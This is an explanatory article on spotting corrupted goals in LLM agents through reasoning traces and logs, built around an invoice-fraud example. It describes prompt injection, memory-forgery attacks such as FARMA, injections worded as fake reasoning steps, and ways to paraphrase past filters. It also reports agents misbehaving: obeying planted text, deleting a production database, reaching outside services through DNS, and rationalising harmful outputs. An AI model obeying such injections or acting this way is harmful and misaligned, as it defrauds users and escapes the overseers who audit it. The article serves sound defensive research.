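# Detecting corrupted goals in LLM agents from their reasoning traces

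## Goals, reasoning traces and the ways a goal is altered

A language-model agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading their results. These tools might search a mailbox, browse the web or make payments. Before it calls a tool or replies, the agent usually writes text in which it works out what to do. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers and security teams read it, or have another program read it, to catch misbehaviour, and keep it as an audit record for investigating problems found later.

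Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, some of it from people who want the agent to do something else. These people can plant an instruction in a web page or an email to change what the agent is working towards, an attack known as prompt injection. The result is a corrupted goal, meaning a goal, target or limit that the agent acts on and that an outsider changed without authority. Detecting one requires comparing what the agent is doing with what its user or operator asked for, and explaining the difference. The reasoning trace seems a natural place to look because the agent states its aims there in plain words. How much the trace helps depends on where in the agent's process it is produced and on what the outsider changed.

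### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It takes in a request, reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, until it has enough to reply. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of one action as

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the language model and p is the user's prompt. Mₜ is the agent's memory, which lasts from one task to the next and holds things like standing instructions and summaries of past conversations. Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory, the list of all earlier actions, each paired with the observation that came back. The tilde means the model samples its action, so the same context can produce different actions. Everything to the right of the bar reaches the model as text. This includes the user's request and any web page or email that a tool has fetched, and the formula gives neither more authority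 than the other. Developers mark off the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight, but attackers can sometimes get around this learned tendency.

The agent produces its reasoning trace after reading an observation and before issuing the next action. This notation has no separate symbol for the trace. The trajectory contains only actions and observations, and the agent's own text appears only in the wider list of inputs that may enter its context. A developer who stored only the trajectory would therefore have a full record of what the agent did, but no reasoning to inspect.

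Who can read the trace depends on who runs the model. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines can store the full trace. The provider of a closed model holds the full trace and often gives the companies that use the model only a summary, or nothing. The person who typed the request may see only the final reply.

An execution log is the stored record of a run. It contains the user's request, the reasoning trace where available, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it, but the trace inside it may still be unfaithful, meaning that the text does not reflect what produced the action.

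### What an attacker can change

For example, an office agent might have access to a mailbox, a register of suppliers and a payment tool. Its user asks it to pay a supplier's invoice for 2,400 euros to the account on file. When the agent opens the invoice, it finds a sentence planted by an attacker that gives a different account for the payment.

If the attack works, the log might contain the request, the call that opened the invoice, the full text of the invoice, a line of reasoning that the supplier has new bank details, a payment of 2,400 euros to the new account, and a cheerful confirmation to the user. The record is complete, and each entry looks like competent work when read on its own.

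The authorised goal in this case has three parts: the action (pay the invoice), the target (the account on file) and the constraint (pay no more than 2,400 euros). An attacker can change any one of them and leave the others alone. The planted sentence changes the target. A made-up late fee would change the constraint, and a request to cancel the order would change the action. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent is paying the invoice will find that it is, even if the money is going to a thief. The reviewer therefore has to compare each part of the agent's goal with the authorised one. Controls outside the reasoning, such as a signed goal declaration or a person's approval, likewise protect the account number only if the person or program doing the check can see it.

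Alterations also differ in how much of the user's task survives. With a *replaced goal*, the agent drops the user's task and does the attacker's instead. With an *added goal*, the agent does both. For example, it pays the invoice correctly and then emails the supplier register to a stranger, so a user who checks that the payment arrived finds nothing wrong. With a *changed target*, the agent does the user's task on the wrong object. A *tilted judgement* is subtler. Suppose the user asked the agent to check that the invoice was genuine before paying, and the invoice included a line claiming that the auditors had already approved it. The line contains no instruction, and the agent keeps the user's goal, target and limits, but it makes a worse decision about whether to pay.

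Some instructions from outsiders are harmless. Invoices routinely ask the payer to quote a reference number, and an agent that does so is serving its user. Siu and colleagues object to an earlier definition that counts any prompt embedded in data as prompt injection, because a detector built on it would flag such requests. They define an indirect prompt injection (one that arrives through content the agent reads) as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not fit the user's task. The planted account number meets both conditions, while the reference number meets at most the first, because quoting it fits the user's task.

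The best-known name for the whole family of attacks comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose lists of common software risks many security teams use. Its Top 10 for agents, released in December 2025, opens with "Agent Goal Hijack". Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's co-lead, defines this as a case in which attackers "manipulate an agent's natural-language input to affect and alter its intended goals", though the slide is still marked as a release candidate. The same deck also describes the agent more briefly as "steered toward someone else's objectives". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cite EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot, as the real incident behind the category. In the variant that the slides describe, an attacker sends an email with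 a hidden instruction into an organisation. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot instead compiles earlier emails and attachments and sends them out, without the employee clicking on anything.

OWASP's definition fits a replaced goal like this one very well. It fits a tilted judgement less well, because the intended goal doesn't change. The definition also refers to natural-language input, so it leaves out an attacker who tampers with the model itself.

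### Routes of manipulation

The invoice example shows how a planted instruction can alter a goal. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, attributes such attacks to the lack of separation between data and instructions. An attacker can type the instruction straight into a chatbot or hide it in a tool's output. The catalogue also describes a gradual form, in which the attacker introduces small sub-goals one at a time and the agent drifts from its original objective while its reasoning still appears logical. A reader looking for a sudden change of direction in the trace would not find one.

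When an attacker poisons an agent's memory, the harm can come long after the attack. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel agent program until its memory lists chartered flights as free, after which bookings go through without payment. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered long-term memory and influenced answers weeks later. Similarly, an email in March could lead the office agent to store a note that the supplier has changed banks. When the user asks for the payment in June, the invoice is clean, and the only trace of the attacker in the June log is a memory record that looks like the agent's own. Such attacks may well become more important because, as Sotiropoulos observes, the industry increasingly adapts agents through memory instead of retraining. This moves risks from a controlled training process into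 daily operation.

Messages from other agents are a third way to alter an agent's goal. Agents that share a job pass plans and results to one another, often without checking who sent a message or whether someone altered it on the way. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description, which the other agents then accept as genuine. An attacker can also succeed without impersonating an agent. If one agent reads invoices and another makes payments, an account number planted in an invoice reaches the payment agent in a message from an agent it trusts, and the payment agent never sees the invoice itself.

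Unlike all of these, altered training happens before the run begins. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can give the model a bias or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The log of a later run may then contain no planted instruction, and tracing the sources of the texts the agent read may reveal nothing. Siu and colleagues exclude training-time manipulation from their threat model, and much of the work on prompt injection also leaves it out.

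### Goal drift without an attacker

Agents also deviate from their goals when no one is attacking them. OWASP lists misaligned behaviour that arises without direct malicious input as a separate threat. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database.

Goal drift is a slower kind of departure. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. The researchers put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In the goal-switching setting, the agent had standing instructions to minimise the portfolio's carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first as a means to that end, until the fund met some condition such as a certain size. It then had to switch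 back to minimising emissions. The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks after the switch, and subtracted this from the share in a baseline run without the profit phase. If the baseline share is 80% and the later share 60%, the drift score is 0.2. A separate score measured the high-emission stocks that the agent kept when it should have sold them.

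Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, half of which added outside pressure. In the hardest variation, however, after 64 steps of profit-seeking, it left many of the old stocks unsold. Models have changed so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the likely mechanism is of more lasting interest. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler text of equal length, drift mostly disappeared. When they filled the context with examples of meaningless replies, the agents increasingly copied them. These results point to agents repeating the pattern of their own past actions, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

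They also asked each agent, at the end, which goal it was following. The answers largely matched the agents' behavior. Agents that had drifted tended to name either a blend of the two goals or just the competing goal. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to infer an agent's goal from its words, but the agents were answering a direct question after the event, and no attacker had given them a reason to make their behavior sound innocent.

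In another setting, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that argued for the competing goal but did not order a change. When the standing instructions only stated the goal, drift scores reached between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. If a rival firm had sent those emails to a real fund, most people would call it manipulation. The agent would behave the same way whether or not the emails came from a rival, so an investigator could tell drift from attack only by provenance, the recorded origin of each piece of text.

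### Four integrity properties

A definition of a correct run makes attacks and accidents easier to sort. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts one from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes, and by analogy an agent is secure if its actions reflect what its user intended. The paper traces failures to untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derives four properties that must hold at once. The last column of the table applies these properties to the invoice.

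| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation from Qu and colleagues | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | An agent asked to summarise an email obeys a line in it and forwards all files to a stranger | The agent obeys the planted sentence and pays the new account |
| Data flow integrity | Data enters a tool call only where its origin permits | A planted line in a log file makes the agent include secret settings in a report to a teammate | A number from the invoice fills the recipient field of the payment |
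| Judgement integrity | Decisions follow the user's objectives and withstand adversarial content | Self-praise inserted in a paper earns it an overly favourable review | A claim of prior approval gets a doubtful invoice accepted |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does what it declares and nothing else | An image-generation add-on secretly sends the user's login key to a remote server | The payment tool sends the money somewhere other than the account entered |

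The planted account number appears in two rows, and which one applies depends on the attacker's phrasing. "Pay this account" is an instruction, and a filter that looks for instructions might catch it. "Our account number is now" followed by digits is a statement of fact, like much of what invoices contain. In that case, the fault is letting an invoice supply a value that should come only from the supplier register. Qu and colleagues discuss data flow mainly in terms of leaks of sensitive data, but their requirement also covers incoming data such as this account number.

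Violations of tool integrity can leave the agent's goal unchanged. For example, the agent may reason correctly and enter the right account, but a malicious tool diverts the payment. Reading the trace cannot reveal the diversion, because the trace contains no error. Malicious tools are a real danger. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular agent system.

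For judgement integrity the paper gives a formula. Let q be the user's query, d the untrusted data that the agent must read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches, such as a review score or a yes or no. Let δ be content that an attacker inserts into d and that is irrelevant to the task, in the sense that it would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. Then for every such δ,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

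where ⊕ stands for the insertion. In words, the decision must come out the same with and without the attacker's addition.

This suggests testing an agent by removing the suspicious passage, running the agent again and comparing the results. Since the agent samples its output, two runs can differ by chance, so a fair comparison takes many runs with the passage and many without it. An execution log covers only one side of the equation, the run that took place. Someone also has to decide what is irrelevant. That is fairly easy for self-praise in a paper, but much harder for a customer's praise of a product, which may be planted or may be honest evidence. A model whose training an attacker has altered so that it always favours one supplier would also satisfy the equation, since its answer is the same with or without δ. It would still violate the requirement in words, because its decisions would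 not follow the user's objectives.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are together sufficient. At each step an agent reasons, constructs an action or executes one, and they match every way of corrupting these operations to a property that rules it out. The argument is sound for the two sources they consider, but it does not cover altered training, which belongs to neither.

None of the eleven defence systems they assess covers all four properties. CaMeL, one of the strongest, derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so nothing the agent reads later can redirect it. It earns full marks for instruction and data flow integrity, but it does not protect the agent's judgement. Flattering text in a paper can still lead a reviewing agent to give it a good score without causing any unauthorised tool calls. In the log of that run, only the reasoning and the verdict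 could reveal the manipulation.

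## Why an accurate log can preserve a corrupted goal

Suppose an auditor opens the log a month after the office agent paid the thief. The agent reasoned that the money should go to the supplier's new account, the payment call matches that reasoning exactly, and nobody has changed the file since the system wrote it. The auditor could fairly call the log accurate, even though it records a theft.

### Three questions about one record

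An auditor can ask whether such a record is unchanged since the system wrote it, whether the reasoning reflects what drove the action, and whether the user or operator authorised the goal.

Cryptography can settle most questions about a log's integrity, meaning whether the file has been changed since it was written. Testing whether the text faithfully reflects the model's computation usually takes experiments on the model. To find out whether anyone authorised the goal, the auditor has to look outside the reasoning, at the user's request, the supplier register and the operator's rules.

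In the invoice case, the answers are yes, yes and no. The agent read that the account had changed, took this as fact, wrote it down and acted on it. Its reasoning is sincere in the ordinary sense. The table shows what an auditor would find in this case and three others, assuming the log is unchanged in all four.

| | Goal intact | Goal corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful reasoning** | The agent writes that it will use the account on file, and does so. Request, reasoning and payment all agree. | The agent writes that the supplier has changed banks and pays the new account. Reasoning and payment agree with each other, and only the request or the supplier register shows the fault. |
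| **Unfaithful reasoning** | The agent takes the right account from memory but writes that it looked it up in the register. The auditor may credit a check that never ran, or investigate a harmless payment. | The agent writes that it is paying the account on file and pays the new one. The reasoning alone looks clean, but the payment call shows the wrong number. |

Checking whether the agent's reasoning matches its actions can expose the corrupted run with unfaithful reasoning, but not the one with faithful reasoning. Agents can also omit an attacker's influence from their reasoning, which is a separate problem. Even solving that problem completely would not help in the invoice case, because the reasoning there already includes everything that mattered to the agent.

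A faithful trace is still useful because it contains specific claims, such as "The supplier has changed banks," which the auditor can check with one phone call. But the same sentence would appear in the log if the user had told the agent about the new account, so the sentence alone doesn't show where the agent got the claim.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

One of the standard tools operators use to protect logs is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different string. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits the tenth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the eleventh. Correcting the stored hash changes the eleventh entry, so the hash stored in the twelfth no longer matches either.

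An intruder who can rewrite the whole file could simply recompute every hash after the edit, so designers add a secret key. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, build a log of an agent's safety checks from entries of the form

eᵢ = (aᵢ, xᵢ, sᵢ, pᵢ, mᵢ), where mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ pᵢ) and pᵢ = mᵢ₋₁

Here aᵢ is the action, xᵢ is its target, and sᵢ is the step number. The code mᵢ authenticates the entry, and pᵢ is a copy of the previous entry's code. HMAC is a standard keyed hash, and ‖ joins pieces of text. Only the trusted program that runs the agent holds the key k, so an intruder can't forge an entry or recompute the chain.

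Someone who cuts entries off the end of a chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so the operator also needs to keep the latest code somewhere else. Anyone who can verify an HMAC holds the key and could therefore forge one. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check, so an outside auditor can confirm who wrote an entry without being able to fake it.

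This protection starts only when an entry is written. The planted sentence enters the log when the agent opens the invoice, and the chain preserves it along with the reasoning it led to. This helps an investigator reconstruct the incident, but it doesn't make the new account legitimate. Rahman and Kim make the same point about signed memory entries. A signature proves that an authorised component wrote the entry, so an attacker who has taken over such a component, for example a plugin with permission to write to memory, gets a valid signature on every false entry.

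For several kinds of origin, *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) separates what a system can verify from what it can't. If a record was imported from elsewhere, the system can verify the document's version, its custody and how it was imported, but not whether the record still applies to the agent's present situation. Provider signatures on a model's hidden reasoning, which Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, have a similar limit. They show where the reasoning came from, but not that anyone authorised the goal in it.

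### Faithful reasoning can still mislead

In the invoice case, the agent reasoned validly from a false premise. An agent can also slant its reasoning towards a conclusion from the start. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) call this *motivated reasoning*, a term borrowed from psychology. The reasoner has an outcome in mind, emphasises the reasons for it and downplays the reasons against it. Howe and Carroll distinguish this from unfaithfulness, because a trace could record the model's reasoning perfectly and still mislead its reader if that reasoning was motivated.

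The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and the other four rewarded it for preferring risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. They then gave the trained model a written "constitution" that demanded the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the constitution more often, and its reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to justify its behavior. In one trace, the model concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would help the fight against racism.

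The monitoring experiment is the most useful one for an auditor. An untrained copy of the same small model judged whether each response followed the constitution, first seeing only the final answer and, in a separate condition, seeing the reasoning too. Howe and Carroll counted the responses that the monitor correctly flagged from the answer alone but approved when it also saw the reasoning. This count rose over training in all five settings.

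A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled by at most 2 of about 60 responses at any stage of training. Howe and Carroll doubted that companies could afford such monitors at scale. That concern is now somewhat dated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. The experiment did not measure whether the traces were faithful, so the claim that faithful reasoning can mislead rests on the definition of faithfulness. The conflict also came from training rather than a planted instruction, so the experiment is closer to the case of an agent with altered training than to that of an agent that has read an invoice containing a planted instruction.

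The design is still easy to borrow. An auditor can compare the user's request with the payment call and write down a verdict before reading the reasoning. If the auditor then changes the verdict from "wrong account" to "fine", they know which sentence persuaded them and can check it against the supplier register.

### When the word "unverified" disappears

Many monitors and auditors never see the original evidence. One program proposes an action, another summarises the case, a memory module stores a shorter version, and the monitor reads that version. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies what happens when these steps preserve the claim that someone authorised an action but omit the fact that nobody checked the claim. Hu calls this *verification-status laundering*, and it can happen without an attacker.

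The main test used 40 risky actions that would be legitimate with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data. The monitor read a note about each one. In one version, the note was marked "(UNVERIFIED)" and attributed the claim of authorisation to a planning agent. In another, it stated as fact that the action was authorised. Hu ran the test on nine open-weight monitors and two hosted models. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the risky actions when the authorisation was presented as unverified and 60% when it was stated as fact. Approvals rose from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the hosted models.

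Two further conditions help to interpret these jumps: a note with no claim about authorisation and a note with a claim marked as verified. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions when the note made no claim, and the bare claim added only about 22 points. Much of its jump therefore comes from removing a warning that had lowered its approval rate. On Llama-3.1-8B the bare claim added about 36 points, which brought approval within a point of the rate for claims marked as verified. The warning had little effect on some monitors. Mistral-7B approved every risky action even when the claim was marked "UNVERIFIED", and Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% with no claim to 99% with one marked as unverified.

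Hu then checked how often ordinary components lose the warning. Summarisers dropped its meaning in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and programs that compress notes for memory lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In a full pipeline, with a summariser and a memory compressor in front of three different monitors, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%. The open-weight models in the main test have at most 14 billion parameters, so these rates may not carry over to stronger monitors, though the DeepSeek result suggests that the problem is not confined to small models.

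Monitors can approve risky actions even when the summary keeps the wording about verification. When Hu used a better summariser, that wording survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the two monitors tested still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the authorisation in the main clause and leave the caveat to a short sentence at the end. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but others ignored the instruction or began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu concludes that the verification status should be attached to the claim as structured data, instead of written as prose that the next model may rewrite.

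In the invoice case, an agent might write that the invoice lists a new account and that no one has confirmed it. Two handoffs later, the monitor receives a message that payment to the new account is authorised. The log records each component's output exactly. An auditor who has every handoff can find where the caveat was dropped, but one who has only the monitor's input and verdict will see a sensible decision based on a clear authorisation.

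### False reasoning that later runs inherit

Memory carries the same weakness from one task to the next. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that there may be no detectable anomaly either when an attacker corrupts the memory or when the corruption takes effect. The planted entry may be a false fact, like the March note about the supplier's bank, or a false memory of the agent's own reasoning.

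*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this second kind, called FARMA. Some agents store their past decisions and look them up to avoid repeating work. The attacker, who can write to this store, first adds three entries recording that the agent has already completed some safety check. Each entry names the agent as its source and is labelled "verified". The attacker then adds entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent, so that the practice seems well established. No entry tells the agent to skip the check, but the agent skips it because its own records appear to show that it has already done the work.

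Against an agent that imports patient records, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials on each of three models. It succeeded about half as often against a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, which had other evidence to consider. The reasoning trace from a successful attack would probably look fine, since the agent would write that earlier runs had validated the source, and this would be a faithful account of why it skipped the check.

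Karamchandani and colleagues also propose a defence, SENTINEL, which screens entries before they reach memory. It cut the attack's success rate to 0% on patient records and 6% on question answering, and it rejected none of 326 genuine traces. One of its five layers labels each entry by its declared source, but removing that layer made no difference because the attacker had declared the agent as the source. A different layer caught the forged entries by scoring them for signs of forgery, such as stock phrases and implausible claims of perfect success. In a preliminary test, an attacker who knew these patterns and paraphrased the entries got past this layer.

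Rahman and Kim confirmed this with a language model that rewrote the forgeries automatically. Against SENTINEL, the reworded notes worked as well as they did with no defence. The notes were plain sentences, for example that a source "has been processed previously", and a filter that rejected them would also reject much of what agents really write. *SMSR* (2026) argues, in a theorem, that an adaptive attacker can always write a fluent, relevant and false entry that passes any deterministic filter that uses only a memory's content and the current query, so guaranteed protection needs a record of each entry's origin made when the entry is written. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found a similar problem in practice, where a screening system that caught most planted instructions rejected none of 360 memories that simply stated falsehoods.

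Rahman and Kim's own solution relies on the keyed log described above, not on the wording of memories. The log records each safety check as it runs, and only the trusted program can write to it. When the agent proposes to skip a check because it remembers running it, the program looks for a matching entry. If it finds none, or if the chain is broken, the check runs. This stopped every forged memory, including reworded ones in 900 trials across three models, and never blocked a skip when the check had actually run.

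How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a match. If the office agent's log records only that it checked "the supplier", the agent could skip checking the new account because it had already checked the old one, so the entry needs to name the account. The formula also currently has no field for the outcome, so an entry shows that the check ran but not whether the account passed. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that the method protects only the decisions a developer has connected to it.

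### Keeping a memory's origin attached

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) presents a defence against a broader problem, the false facts and workflows that an agent picks up from outside. Agents condense what they have read into short notes. A web page might contain the words "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup", and the resulting note may describe resuming that workflow as the user's own habit. The note then keeps the trigger for the action but omits its untrusted source.

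Their defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), stores the origin of each memory in fields that the platform fills in and the language model cannot edit. Origins have a fixed order of authority: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed, system. For each claim q in a memory m, the rule is

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ supports q }

where the oᵢ are the observations behind the claim. In words, a claim never gains more authority than its least trusted source, however the model rephrases it. The only exception is an upgrade that the platform has recorded for that particular user, target and kind of action. Before each tool call, PPMF finds the memories that supply the call's arguments and compares their authority with the risk. Reading requires only an external source, but a purchase, a message to the outside world or a change of password requires a memory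 that the user has confirmed.

With this in place, the March note about the supplier's new bank would still be labeled "external" in June. The agent could mention the note to the user but could not pay the account based on it.

In one set of 30 attacks, 93% succeeded without a defence, and a prompt-injection filter did not change that rate. A content filter cut it to 20% but blocked half of the legitimate actions. With PPMF, no attack succeeded and all 12 legitimate actions went through. The same pattern appeared in a test where success required a real change on a local web server, and on 3,680 web pages adapted from another benchmark.

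The zero is less surprising than it looks, because every attack in these tests is a high-risk action that no user has confirmed, and PPMF refuses exactly those actions. Tests that removed parts of the system show more about why it works. A filter that looked for signs of origin after the model had condensed the notes was useless, because the signs had gone. Notes that described their origin in readable text did not stop the agent either. In one test with such notes and no check on the tool call, 97% of attacks succeeded. This agrees with Hu's finding that a caveat in prose is weak protection. Without reliable origins, the check stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action in most of the tests.

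Attackers can then target the labels themselves. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they lowered 10% of the risk labels, 11.2% did. Missing labels are safer, because the system treats them as unknown. With 20% of the origins missing, the system blocked every attack but allowed only 81% of legitimate actions. The defence does not cover cases where an attacker tricks the user into confirming the new account.

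Other work on memory shows why systems need to track the origin of information through every step. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that limiting the influence of untrusted sources stopped the attack until the attacker passed the same falsehood through a tool that the agent trusted. The attack then succeeded every time, unless the system applied the original source's low trust to the tool's output, as PPMF does. How a system uses origin also matters. *Utility Under Attack* tested a memory system that treated origin as one factor in ranking memories, rather than as a condition they had to meet, and found it no better than having no defence.

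These protections also cause problems when there is no attacker. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), which tested such a system on six current models, reports extra confirmations and lost details. When the system merged a trusted note with an untrusted one, it began to treat the user's own statements as untrusted, so the agent asked for the same information again. A real supplier that emails new bank details would face the same obstacle as the thief.

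### How much evidence recent incidents left

Logs can still help catch misbehaviour. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) examines recent cases in which AI systems pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved, such as hacking other companies. Rein finds that current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding such behaviour, and that these incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other records. In one case at OpenAI, an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

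These incidents are good evidence that traces and logs help when the action is plainly out of bounds. A single log entry can reveal that an office agent has started breaking into another company's servers. But an entry for a payment to a supplier doesn't reveal that an outsider has changed only the account number, and the incidents provide little evidence about such cases. Traces and logs may also become less informative. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

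Rein does not take the present situation for granted either. He argues that if an agent may be an adversary, its transcripts, reasoning and actions are untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them need the protection given to security-critical infrastructure. The invoice shows one practical reason. The log contains the attacker's sentence word for word, so a language model checking the log for trouble also reads that sentence, and a line addressed to "the reviewer of this payment" could be aimed at that model.

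## What a redirected agent's reasoning shows and leaves out

An auditor looking for the office agent's theft does better to break its reasoning into parts and ask where each one came from. The reasoning sounds sensible when read straight through, so an auditor who checks only for that will miss the theft.

### A procedure for reading a trace

Before opening the trace, the auditor reads the user's request and the operator's rules and lists the authorised actions, targets and limits. In the invoice case, the action is paying the invoice, the target is the account on file and the limit is 2,400 euros.

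The auditor then lists every goal, target and limit that the agent acts on in its reasoning. Some are easy to miss. An agent may mention an extra goal in passing ("after updating the contact details"), and a dropped limit may appear only as a check that the agent decides it can skip. The list should also include every tool call and all its arguments, even if they don't appear in the reasoning.

For each item, such as an account number or a goal, the auditor looks for where it first entered the context. A text search of the log is enough for an account number, but goals take more reading because agents usually rephrase them. The item may have come from the user, the operator, a tool result, a memory or another agent. If it first appears in the agent's own reasoning, the agent inferred it or made it up, or the log is missing something the agent read.

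The last step is to compare each item with the request. An item passes if the user asked for it or if the request left that choice to the item's source. For example, "Pay to the account on file" leaves the choice of account only to the supplier register. Other items require judgement about whether they serve the request and whether their source had the authority to set them.

Suppose the agent wrote that the user wants the invoice paid, that the amount is 2,400 euros, that the new account is the right one because the supplier has changed banks, and that it will quote reference 4471. The auditor's notes might look like this.

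| Item | First appearance in the log | Comparison with the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | User's request | The user asked for it | Authorised |
| Pay 2,400 euros | User's request, repeated in the invoice | The amounts match | Authorised |
| Use the new account | Invoice | The user specified the account on file | Conflict |
| Quote reference 4471 | Invoice | The user didn't mention it, but it serves the payment | Harmless |
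| The supplier has changed banks | Invoice | The user didn't mention it | Needs checking with the supplier |

The last item is a factual claim, but it belongs on the list because the choice of account depends on it. In cases of tilted judgement, claims like this may be the only evidence in the reasoning.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, used an automatic version of this search to label runs in a study of when agents decide to follow injections. Their program counted a run as following the attacker if the agent made a call that changed something and contained one of the attacker's identifiers, such as an account number or email address. It ignored values that the user had supplied. Where it could assign a label, the program flagged every attack that the benchmark's own check counted as successful. It also flagged partial successes, such as a transfer to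 the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. But it couldn't label 19 of the starting points in the travel tasks, where the attacker's goal needed no harmful call or the attacker's identifiers also appeared in the user's request. An auditor doing a text search will have the same problem if, for example, the attacker and the user name the same hotel.

### How planted instructions appear in real traces

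*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as collecting bad reviews of a pizza restaurant, and came across a planted passage with a button or link. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked, which happened in 948 of 3,780 runs. Rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. All six models tested date from 2025, and some newer ones are much harder to redirect. On a different benchmark, Jia and colleagues got DeepSeek-v4-flash to follow an injected instruction in only 1 of 120 runs.

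The TRAP paper includes a few hand-picked reasoning traces. They illustrate how agents go wrong but not how often each pattern occurs.

Sometimes the agent states in its reasoning that it is following the planted instruction. In a calendar task, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it needed to click a link to view the content, "as instructed by the page". This is the easiest case for an auditor because the trace shows both the step and its source, and the user never asked the agent to take instructions from the page. In a second run with the same setup, the model called the link a distraction and ignored it. An auditor who reruns a suspicious task once and gets a clean trace therefore learns little about the original run.

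In the published examples, the agent more often treats the planted instruction as a step the user's task requires. Claude Sonnet 3.7, looking for bad pizza reviews, found a supposed admin policy in four of the review slots. It concluded that it had to accept the terms and conditions to see the full reviews, and clicked. DeepSeek-R1, looking for a new deadline in an email, reasoned that it needed to click a button "to reveal the content".

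Both agents were still pursuing the user's goal. An auditor who asked only what the agent was trying to achieve would find nothing wrong, because the agent's mistake was believing that the click was necessary. An auditor can test this belief by checking whether anything besides the planted passage supports it. In the pizza case, the only evidence for the terms and conditions was text in the review slots, where any customer can write.

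Attackers can write their instructions to encourage this mistake. Some of the TRAP injections contained a numbered list of "reasoning steps", meant to make the agent treat the attacker's plan as its own. This method accounted for 226 of the 948 successful attacks. Korgul and colleagues also reworded some injections to fit the user's task, for example by promising access to "the details of the event" instead of "this content". This raised successful attacks from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. These are small samples from two tasks, but they suggest the most effective injections may also be the hardest to recognise in a trace, because the agent describes the attacker's step in the language of the user's request.

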